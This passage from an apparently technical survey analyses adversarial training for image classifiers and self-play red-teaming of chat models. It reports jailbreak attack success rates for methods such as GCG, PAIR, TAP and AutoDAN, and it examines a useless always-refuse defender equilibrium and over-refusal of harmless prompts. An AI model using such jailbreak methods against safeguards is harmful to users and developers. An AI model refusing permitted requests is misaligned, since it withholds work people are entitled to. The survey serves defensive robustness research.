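*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) removes the need for separate weights by rescaling the gradient to offset the distortion between weights and outputs. In its example, two small networks play rock-paper-scissors and both learn to choose each move a third of the time. That game has only three moves, and the rescaling needs information about how the weights affect all of them.

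The guarantee that Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved for very wide two-layer networks depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Its smallest singular value, σ, measures how strongly the weights affect the combination of outputs they affect least. If L has strong curvature μ in a player's outputs, the payoff satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in that player's weights with constant μσ². Random initial weights and a large width make σ positive at the start, and a bound on the total distance the weights move keeps it from shrinking too far.

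| Condition | In the theorem | In chat-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One hidden layer with a smooth activation | Dozens of layers with attention |
| Width | On the order of μ²n³/d for n samples of d numbers | For 26,000 prompts of 4,096 numbers, about 4 billion units if μ = 1; Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 per layer |
| Initialisation | Gaussian weights whose two standard deviations have a product of at most order 1/√(d × width) | Weights from pretraining |
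| Payoff | Smooth, with strong curvature in each player's outputs and a bilinear coupling | Bilinear in whole-sequence probabilities, with curvature only from the KL penalty |
| Step sizes | Fixed: 1/L′ for the attacker and m²/(18L′³) for the defender | Adaptive, usually on a decreasing schedule |

L′ bounds how fast the payoff's gradient changes, and m is the attacker's Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. The timescale ratio γ is therefore 18(L′/m)², which is at least 18 and reaches 1,800 when L′ is ten times m. A developer could choose such step sizes if L′ and m were known. Random initialisation is harder to accept because it would discard the pretrained model that the training is meant to protect.

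The KL penalty only partly meets the curvature condition. Its curvature in q_i is β/q_i, which grows without limit as q_i approaches zero, so no finite L′ bounds the curvature for all distributions.

The condition on σ fails more fundamentally. The chat-model payoff is bilinear only in the probabilities of whole prompts and replies. A network with 8 billion weights can't control 10⁹⁴ prompt probabilities independently, so its Jacobian has σ = 0. Even in the table with a separate score for every prompt, σ is at most about as large as the smallest probability. A prompt with probability 10⁻⁹ reduces the constant μσ² to the order of 10⁻¹⁸μ, which makes the guaranteed rate of progress negligible. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also interpret a σ near zero to mean that some strategies remain unexplored.

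## Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers offer the best measurements of the deviation gain, because the pixel budget defines exactly which attacks are allowed and gradients help to search among them. Most papers report accuracy under attack instead of loss. If a classifier's accuracy is 50% under the training attack and 46% under a stronger search, the deviation gain is at least four percentage points of error.

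### Many starting points, similar losses

In their restart experiment, Mądry and colleagues used five test images from CIFAR10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the pixel budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the budget.

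If these maxima are typical, the loss at any of them is a good estimate of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

The experiment can't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, as the paper acknowledges. A maximum's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. 100,000 random starts have a 95% chance of landing at least once in a basin that fills 0.003% of the permitted box, but they will usually miss much smaller basins. An attack on a CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a region that spans 99% of the permitted range of every number fills only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box. So a basin can be wide in every direction and still be almost impossible to hit at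 random. An attacker with a better starting point, such as an attack that worked on a similar network, might still reach such a maximum.

Small differences in loss also matter when an image is close to the decision boundary. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of test images correctly under a single 40-step search like the one used in training. With 20 random starts and 100 steps, its accuracy fell to 89.3%, so its error rate rose by more than half. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a gap of similar size on CIFAR10. A search with 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but adding 1,000 random starts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points.

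Extra random starts don't always make an attack much stronger. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked an ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Using ten random starts instead of one lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%.

The same paper contains a rare direct measurement of what a gradient search misses. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks and computed their exact worst-case accuracy with mixed-integer linear programming. This method represents each ReLU unit by an on-off variable and can therefore search every perturbation within the budget. The network trained with PGD had 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten starts, and its exact worst-case accuracy was 96.7%.

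The attacker could thus still gain about one percentage point of error. This is small in absolute terms, but it means PGD missed more than a third of the images that an attacker could have turned into errors. The network misclassified 0.8% of the images without any attack, PGD added about 1.5 points, and the best attacks would have added 2.5. These figures are for a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the network was trained with a budget of 0.3. At 0.3 the exact calculation was too large to finish, as it is for networks trained on larger datasets.

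### Gradients that mislead the search

PGD can fail badly when the gradient doesn't lead towards better attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative. New attacks within the original budgets defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

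One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the loss is constant between jumps and its slope there is zero. Almost every attack is then trivially a local maximum, because small changes to it don't affect the loss. The defence's designers trained and tested their CIFAR10 network using a special seven-step search over the encoded values, and measured 80% accuracy.

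Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding but replaced its slope with that of a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which was 50 percentage points lower than under the attack used in training. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no such encoding, kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had evidently made the network less robust by weakening the attack it was trained against.

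Other defences in the study add randomness, so the gradient from a single run is a poor estimate of the average gradient. One defence randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten runs reduced this defence's accuracy to 0%.

Developers can detect some of these failures without knowing the best attack, because the worst-case loss has to obey certain inequalities. A larger budget can't lower it. An attacker who sees the weights can't do worse than one who doesn't, since the first could copy the second. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its original evaluation, where attacks made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the direct search. Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when a single-step attack beats a multi-step one or random sampling finds errors that gradient-based search misses. The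 network of Mądry and colleagues passed all these checks, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claimed robustness. Their failed attempt is better evidence than the restart experiment alone, because they were free to design new searches.

### The collapse of single-step training

A multi-step search takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have tried to train with a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. It finds the best attack if the loss is linear within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR10 network this way and obtained 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against seven-step PGD. The network's accuracy on unmodified images was only 90.3%, so the FGSM attack raised its accuracy instead of lowering it.

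Wong and colleagues found that single-step training can work if the search starts at a random point. They tested several versions on CIFAR10 with a budget of 8, using PGD with 50 steps and ten starts as the final attack:

| Search used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
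| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In the failed runs, robustness to PGD rises and then suddenly disappears. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on training data but worse on test data, it makes accuracy under PGD fall to zero on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack and reports that it also occurs with a different single-step attack.

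Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within its budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass, so the gradient at the original image then gave almost no information about the rest of the budget.

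A small example shows how training can produce this. Let the payoff be

f(x, y) = 1 + sin(xy),

with x between 0.5 and 5 and y between −1 and 1. A single-step attacker starts at y = 0, where the slope is positive, and jumps to y = 1, so the training loss is 1 + sin x. While x is below π/2, the payoff rises all the way to y = 1. The single step then finds the best attack, and training lowers x to 0.5, which is the best defender. But if x ever passes π/2, training raises it to 3π/2, or about 4.71. The training loss there is 0, the lowest possible value, although the attack y = 1/3 has a payoff of 2, the highest possible value. The defender is optimal against the attacker it trained with and as bad as any defender against a better one.

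In the cosine game in an earlier section, the attacker had found a local maximum. Here y = 1 is one of the attacker's worst choices against x = 4.71, so the pair isn't a local minimax point, and a search with steps of 0.25 would find an attack with a payoff of 1.92. Collapse is thus evidence about attackers that fail to reach even a local maximum, and it doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by leaving one.

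*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the collapse as a form of gradient masking, which connects it with the failures Athalye and colleagues found in other defences. The designers of most of those defences had built in the uninformative gradients, usually unintentionally, whereas a network trained with FGSM learns to produce them because they lower the training loss. A small change in the network may be enough to cause the collapse. In a network with one layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to a single filter that amplified small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

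Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by exposing the network to attacks throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD attacks forced into the corners of the box. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety wasn't essential. They argue instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which keeps it where the loss is closer to linear. Reducing the FGSM step from 8 to 7, with no randomness, gave 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

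Neither random starts nor training with two PGD steps removes the underlying problem. Random starts failed completely once the budget reached 10, and two-step training also collapsed at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented collapse, even at a budget of 32, by adding a penalty for poor gradient alignment, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer fast methods overcome collapse.

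### Danskin's theorem and tied attacks

Even a perfect search leaves a question about the defender's update. The update holds the attack fixed, although changing the weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem describes when this is harmless. Suppose that f and its gradient in x are continuous and that the attacker chooses from a closed and bounded set. If the defender moves in a direction u, the worst-case loss initially changes at the rate

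φ′(x; u) = max over all best attacks y of u·∇ₓf(x, y).

When there is a single best attack y*, the gradient of φ is ∇ₓf(x, y*), and a small enough step against it lowers φ. The attacker's readjustment doesn't change φ to first order, because a small shift away from a maximum gains the attacker almost nothing.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion that doesn't require a single best attack. Their proof takes the gradient g at any one of the best attacks and correctly shows that φ rises in the direction g at a rate of at least |g|². They then inferred that φ falls in the direction −g. The inference works for a smooth function, where reversing the direction reverses the sign of the rate. It can fail at a kink, because the rate in the direction −g is also a maximum over all the tied attacks, and another tied attack may make it positive.

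The simplest case is the payoff xy, with y between −1 and 1. Its worst-case loss is φ(x) = |x|, and at x = 0 all attacks tie. At y = 1 the gradient in x is 1, so an update with step size η moves the defender from 0 to −η and raises φ from 0 to η. No step could have lowered φ, since x = 0 already minimizes it.

Latorre and colleagues propose a correction that uses several attacks at once. It looks for the shortest weighted average of their gradients, which gives the steepest descent. In the two-weight example from the opening section, the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), so the method lowers only x₁. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* explains that the set of tied attacks can be infinite, so in practice the method has to use a finite sample.

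Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties also make φ rise when the step is too large. Suppose the second attack in that example starts 0.02 below the first. A step of size 0.01 lowers the first payoff by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.03, so φ rises by 0.01. A small enough step prevents this rise for a near-tie, but not for an exact tie. Because the losses in the restart experiment fall in a narrow band, any one maximum is a good estimate of the worst-case loss but a poor guide to how the defender should change.

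*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the gradient can even be zero if PGD settles on the wrong attack. Training then stops, although the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues offer the steady decline of their training loss as evidence that the method works anyway. But they measure that loss on the attacks PGD finds, so it would also decline if the network were learning to make PGD miss stronger attacks. Later attacks by other researchers make this explanation unlikely for the networks Mądry and colleagues trained.

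### Proofs about the inner search

Several theorems show that gradient search succeeds for simple networks, but they prove different kinds of success.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum. With a small step size η, it needs on the order of 1/η² steps. Their assumptions are:

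- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation, random weights and a squared-error loss.
- The number of hidden units is at least of order d^(5/2) for inputs of d numbers, or about 500 million for CIFAR10 if constants are ignored.
- The attacker has a small Euclidean budget, which must shrink slowly as the network gets wider.
- The network's prediction is wrong by at least some fixed amount everywhere in the budget.

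The theorem assumes random weights, which describe a network before training, so it doesn't cover the point where collapse occurs. It also guarantees only a local maximum. However, Deng and colleagues found that the local maxima concentrate better when the inputs and the budget are scaled down together, which may partly explain the narrow band that Mądry and colleagues saw.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves that the PGD search converges for two-layer networks of any width and with any initial weights. In this proof, the attacker maximises −ℓ(−z) instead of the usual loss ℓ(z), where z is the margin by which the correct class wins. With the logistic loss, ℓ(z) is almost flat when the network is confidently right, but −ℓ(−z) stays steep, so the attack keeps moving towards an error. The guarantee for the whole of training also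 assumes that a linear classifier could separate the data, which is not true of photographs.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training of deep ReLU networks brings the loss against the attack used in training within ε of the lowest worst-case loss available near the initial weights. The required width grows as H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, that is more than 600 billion units, before constants.

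The theorem of Gao and colleagues holds for any attack method, including one that leaves every image unchanged, so it implies nothing about φ. A network that had collapsed under FGSM training could satisfy the theorem's conclusion, because its loss against FGSM is low. A claim about robustness would require a separate proof that the training attack stays close to the best attack as the weights change.

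### Testing against several attacks

Any one attack can fail, so a careful evaluation uses several. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the most damaging attack against it, instead of averaging each attack's results over the whole test set. If two attacks each reduce accuracy to 50% but succeed on different halves of the images, the combined accuracy is zero.

AutoAttack, published by Croce and Hein in 2020, is a standard ensemble of diverse attacks that need no tuning. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein re-tested most of the recent defences and found that ordinary PGD training held up best among methods without additional data. Other defences had been reported to improve on it, but their robustness had been overstated. This favours PGD training over the other defences of the time, though AutoAttack is only a search and can miss attacks that would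 succeed.

Some of the gap between attacks comes from the objective rather than from local maxima, because the attack with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error. Robey and colleagues run a separate search for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score, and keep the result with the largest difference. If each search found its global maximum, the attack would cause an error whenever any permitted attack could. But the objectives are still nonconcave, so PGD may not find those maxima. On CIFAR10, the method takes nine searches per image.

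The gaps of roughly four points for multi-step training come from networks built between 2017 and 2019. These gaps show that a good local search can come fairly close to stronger searches, but they aren't estimates of the gaps for the best classifiers of 2026.

### Changes outside the pixel budget

A classifier can also fail because the attacker makes a kind of change that training never allowed. Let φ⁺ be the worst-case loss when the attacker may use these additional changes as well. Its excess over the training loss has two parts:

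φ⁺(x) − f(x, y*) = [φ(x) − f(x, y*)] + [φ⁺(x) − φ(x)].

The first bracket is the deviation gain, which a better search during training could reduce. The second is the effect of widening the permitted set, which can be large even if every training attack was the best possible. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes a corresponding reservation when it says that adversarial training gives good robustness at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

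The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows how a defence can become specialised. They found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which subtracted a threshold from every pixel and set negative results to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a black pixel (value 0) by the full budget of 0.3 has no effect on the network, but raising it by 0.6 does. The filter therefore blocks a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, but lets through a change of 0.6 to a single pixel, which moves it only 0.6.

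An attacker who can change a few pixels by a lot might therefore succeed where the trained attacker fails. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used attacks of this general kind, measured by the sum of their pixel changes instead of the largest change. Athalye and colleagues cite such attacks as evidence that training only against attacks with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

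Mądry and colleagues had reported a more favourable result, with fairly high accuracy under PGD attacks of Euclidean length up to 4.5. But a pixel well below the threshold has zero gradient, so PGD may miss the large changes that would cross it. Their test could therefore have understated the effect of the new perturbation type because PGD searched that type poorly. To distinguish a weak effect from a poor search, an evaluator has to search each perturbation type thoroughly and report the results for each separately.

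Widening the training budget isn't always possible either. The paper on L₁-based attacks retrained the MNIST network with per-pixel budgets of up to 1.0 and had no success above 0.3. Mądry and colleagues note that no defence can work above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, but this doesn't explain the failures between 0.3 and 0.5.

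## Safety theorems and measurements for language-model self-play

Attacks on chat models can use any text, with no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in image attacks. No search can cover every text, so several research groups have used game theory to seek a safety guarantee. The best-known result concerns Self-RedTeam, in which one network both writes the attacks and answers them. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt, even prompts the attacker never sends.

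The theorem assumes a judge that scores replies in a particular way. In terms of the payoff f, an unsafe reply costs the defender 1, a refusal costs 0, and any other safe reply costs between −1 and 0, with lower values for more helpful replies. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose (x*, y*) is a Nash equilibrium, but x* gives an unsafe reply to some prompt p.
2. The attacker could switch to a policy that always sends p. The payoff would then be 1, the highest possible.
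3. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so f(x*, y*) must already be 1.
4. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which gives a payoff of 0 against any attacker.
5. This switch lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so x* was not a best reply and the pair was not an equilibrium.

Chat models usually sample their replies, and in that case the same steps prove only that the average payoff on every prompt is at most 0. A defender could meet this condition on some prompt by giving a perfect answer 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, for an average of −0.2. But on a prompt with no helpful safe answer, the lowest possible payoff is 0, so any chance of an unsafe reply would push the average above 0.

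Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one.

### The attacker's jump to a single prompt

Step 2 replaces the attacker's current policy with one that always sends the same prompt. This change can't increase the attacker's reward at a Nash equilibrium, but it can at a local equilibrium in the weights, where only small weight changes are guaranteed not to increase it.

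The earlier attacker has a single weight w, between 0 and 4, that sets the probabilities of three prompts. Suppose the defender refuses prompts 1 and 2 but gives an unsafe reply to prompt 3. At w = 0, the attacker sends prompt 3 with probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The payoff is equally small, and both players' slopes are below 10⁻¹⁶. The attacker would still gain by raising w slightly, but the gain is far too small to detect in training. If it jumped to w = 4, it would send prompt 3 almost every time and the payoff would rise to about 1.

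Imprecise convergence alone would not ruin the theorem. If neither player could gain more than ε by any change, however large, the same steps would show that the average payoff on every prompt is at most 2ε. The proof fails when the comparison covers only small changes in weights. (A small shift of probability towards p would be enough, since the payoff is linear in the attacker's distribution, but there may be no small weight change that produces it.)

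### If the defender may not refuse everything

Liu and colleagues train on the theorem's game with added rewards for correct formatting and for rewrites that keep the seed request's label, harmful or harmless. To connect the two games, they treat these added rewards as restrictions on the players. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless queries. They conclude that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game.

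The proof does not work under the restriction, because step 4 uses a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction forbids. At equilibrium, x* still has the lowest worst-case loss of any permitted defender against the permitted attackers. It is therefore safe on every prompt only if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

A selective defender, which refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely, would repair step 4. But its existence is a much stronger assumption than the original one, because it has to recognise every disguised request, while a defender can refuse everything without telling prompts apart. If a network can't distinguish a certain harmful prompt from a harmless one, and the rules require it to answer harmless prompts at least 95% of the time, it will also answer the harmful prompt at least 95% of the time. An equilibrium can include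 this failure.

The attacker's restriction affects step 2, since an attacker that always sends p never writes a harmless prompt. If half its prompts must be harmless, like half the seeds, it can send p only half the time. If the defender answers the harmless half perfectly, the average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. This is no higher than the payoff from refusing everything, so the contradiction disappears even if the defender is allowed to refuse everything. A selective defender would restore the contradiction, with a payoff of −½ or lower.

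The proof also requires the training reward to give more weight to harmlessness than to correct refusal decisions. The defender gains or loses h depending on whether its reply is harmless, and s depending on whether it correctly chose to answer or refuse. If the judge labels a prompt harmless and the defender gives a harmful reply, the defender loses h but gains s for not refusing. This reply scores the same as a refusal when h = s, so h must be larger than s for the refusal to score higher.

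In practice, training replaces the restrictions with penalties of fixed size. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough penalty brings the solution of the penalised game close to that of the restricted game. They compare only the solutions of the two games and do not establish whether training finds either.

### Safe equilibria without useful answers

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, which applies even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no safe reply scores higher than a refusal. Refusing everything is then a best response for the defender. Every attack on that defender has a payoff of 0, so the attacker cannot gain by changing its attacks, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender is useless.

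An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible, is also in equilibrium with the same attacker. Both equilibria have a payoff of 0, so the payoff can't distinguish them. La Malfa and colleagues derive the always-refuse equilibrium for attackers close to a reference policy, but the argument doesn't need this limit, because even an attacker far from that policy gains nothing against a defender that refuses everything.

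The objection applies more to the theorem's game than to the training, where harmless seeds make refusing everything a poor strategy. Those seeds also make the theorem's proof inapplicable to the training. After training, Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-14B defender still complied with 96.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 99.2% before.

### A best reply to every prompt

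Wen and colleagues use a stricter notion of equilibrium for MAGIC, which gives the attacker its own weights. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that if a safe refusal is always available, every reply the defender gives with positive probability in such an equilibrium is safe. This holds because a best reply does at least as well as refusing, and a defender that sometimes gave a worse reply could improve by dropping it.

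This improves on the theorem of Liu and colleagues by covering each sampled reply instead of the average. It also excludes the always-refuse equilibrium, because refusing isn't a best reply to a harmless question.

But the proof doesn't use the attacker. In place of the attacker's jump, it assumes that the defender gives a best reply to every prompt, which is already most of the conclusion. MAGIC's training can't directly establish that assumption. In each defender update, the attacker writes one prompt for each seed sampled from a set of 30,000 requests, and the defender learns from its own replies to those prompts. Whether it gives a best reply to any other prompt depends on how well the network generalises.

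AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, isn't zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues expected this to make the attacker's task too easy and the resulting defender weak. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, and reward the defender for deflecting harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

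This directs the attacker towards the failures people care about, but the defender's loss at equilibrium may no longer be its worst-case loss. At a zero-sum equilibrium, no attack hurts the defender more than the current one. An AdvGame equilibrium only ensures that no other attack earns the attacker a higher reward, so an attack that produces gibberish could still be worse for the defender.

AdvGame has a unique equilibrium when each player can set every probability separately, but the defender's replies at that equilibrium need not be safe. The KL penalty gives every prompt some probability, so the defender must give a best reply to all of them, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The penalty also keeps the probability of every unsafe reply above zero.

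### One network in two roles

Steps 2 and 4 of the original proof each change only one player. In Self-RedTeam both players use the same weights, so an update that improves the attacks can also change the defence. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker until the network is merely consistent with itself.

Their derivation doesn't establish this. They show that when a defence succeeds, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely, and that when an attack succeeds, the update does the reverse. But the same changes would occur if the attacker and defender had separate weights. They also suggest that a defender update can improve both roles at once if the two roles' gradients align. This is impossible in a zero-sum game, because the attacker's score is always the negative of the defender's.

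Experiments provide some evidence of interference. Liu and colleagues sampled several thousand attack attempts from each of five training runs and found that the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused in 25% of them. The refusal rate was 7% for a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed, and at most 0.11% for three Qwen models. Sharing weights may spread the defender's caution to the attacker, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the Qwen attackers and defenders share weights too. Llama also refuses many attack-writing requests before any self-play training.

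### Results against the attacker used in training

Liu and colleagues report that the defender's replies to attacks generated during training level off at close to 100% harmless. They take this as a sign that training has moved towards the safe defender described by the theorem. They measure harmlessness with WildGuard, the same classifier that supplies the reward.

This figure measures f(x*, y*), so it is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The defenders trained on fixed attacks looked just as safe in training, yet they often failed on new prompts. A weak attacker would produce the same curve as a strong defender. The curve could also have levelled off partly because of the learning rate, which had fallen by about two thirds when training stopped.

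In a more informative test, Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several stages of training and paired them with one another on 320 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attackers improved early on, the defenders then adapted, and later attackers made little further progress. Wen and colleagues interpret this as convergence toward equilibrium.

Pairing attackers and defenders from different checkpoints can reveal cycles, in which a late defender fails against an early attacker. But all the attackers come from one run, so they may all miss the same attacks. The attacker also stops learning from a seed when all its prompts for that seed fail equally, so its progress against a good defender could stop even if a better attack exists.

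### Attackers from other training runs

La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam against attackers that had not trained with it. Their own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights, one for each role. They gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite. GPT-5.4 judged the replies and counted a success only if the defender had given substantive harmful help. The results, as attack success rates, were:

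| Attacker | Original 3B model | Original 7B model | Other method's 3B defender | Other method's 7B defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

The ABS attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time against defenders of a kind that had looked almost perfect in training. These results aren't directly comparable with the training results because the requests and the judge both differ. La Malfa and colleagues also give no success rate for Self-RedTeam's own attacker against its own defender under the conditions the ABS attackers faced. If the results were comparable, the deviation gain would be at least about 15 percentage points.

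They also conclude that Self-RedTeam's defenders are much more permissive than theirs, but the table doesn't show this. The 17% and the 6% come from different attackers as well as different defenders. Against the same original models, the ABS attackers were two to three times as successful, which could account for most of the gap. A fair comparison would test both defenders against the same attacker.

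The samples are small too. Self-RedTeam's training reduced the ABS attacker's success rate from 35% to 17% on the 3B model, a drop of about three standard errors. On the 7B model the rate fell from 24% to 18%, which could be chance.

Paulus and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, in which several attacks face the same defenders on HarmBench's test set. Their own trained attacker writes ten prompts per request and succeeds if any of them works. TAP is a relative of PAIR that searches over a branching set of prompts. The attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B were:

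| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Attacks on AdvGame's defender succeed 11.3% of the time when they come from its training partner and 25.3% of the time when they come from GCG. This 14-point gap is a direct estimate of what an attacker can gain by switching from the attack found in training, and it is about the same for Llama (9.7% against 24.4%). The gap is only a lower bound on the full deviation gain, and part of it may come from GCG's access to the defender's gradients.

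The other two attacks did no better than this defender's training attacker, which was therefore a fair guide to its weaknesses against attacks in readable language. It would have been a poor guide to the weaknesses of Self-RedTeam's defender, against which AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 40.9% of requests.

### The case for co-training

Supporters of co-training can accept that the theorems don't describe a finished training run, because their main argument is that a changing opponent forces both players to keep learning. Against a fixed defender, an attacker can find one successful approach and repeat it. If the defender learns to resist that approach, the attacker has to find another, so the defender trains on a wider range of attacks than anyone collected in advance.

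Liu and colleagues found evidence of this widening. They trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play, sampled about 250 attacks from each, and asked GPT-4o to assign every attack to one of 35 published tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how evenly an attacker uses them, was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. Wen and colleagues also observed their attacker combining strategies in ways that were absent from its worked examples.

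Co-trained defenders also improve against attacks they never trained on. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench with GPT-4o as judge. MAGIC lowered the success rate of all five automated attacks:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
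| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Liu and colleagues got similar results on the 14B model, where the success rate of PAIR fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and that of AutoDAN from 17.0% to 10.5%. A separate HarmBench classifier scored these attacks, so the improvement isn't limited to the training judge's scores. Training with Qwen3Guard as the judge also improved results measured by WildGuard.

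The gains don't require a large loss of ability. AdvGame's Qwen defender scored 71.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both before and after training. Self-play took only 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, mainly because it generated additional prompts.

The improvements appear across different attacks, judges and research groups, which is strong evidence that the training does more than teach a defender to beat one partner. But they are much smaller in conversations. Wen and colleagues used X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns and tries ten approaches per request. At least one approach worked on 94.9% of requests without MAGIC and 85.4% with it. In Liu and colleagues' test of the 14B model, the rate fell from 76% to 66%, a difference of only five requests out of 50.

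The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. Four groups tested Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts:

| Measured by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% |

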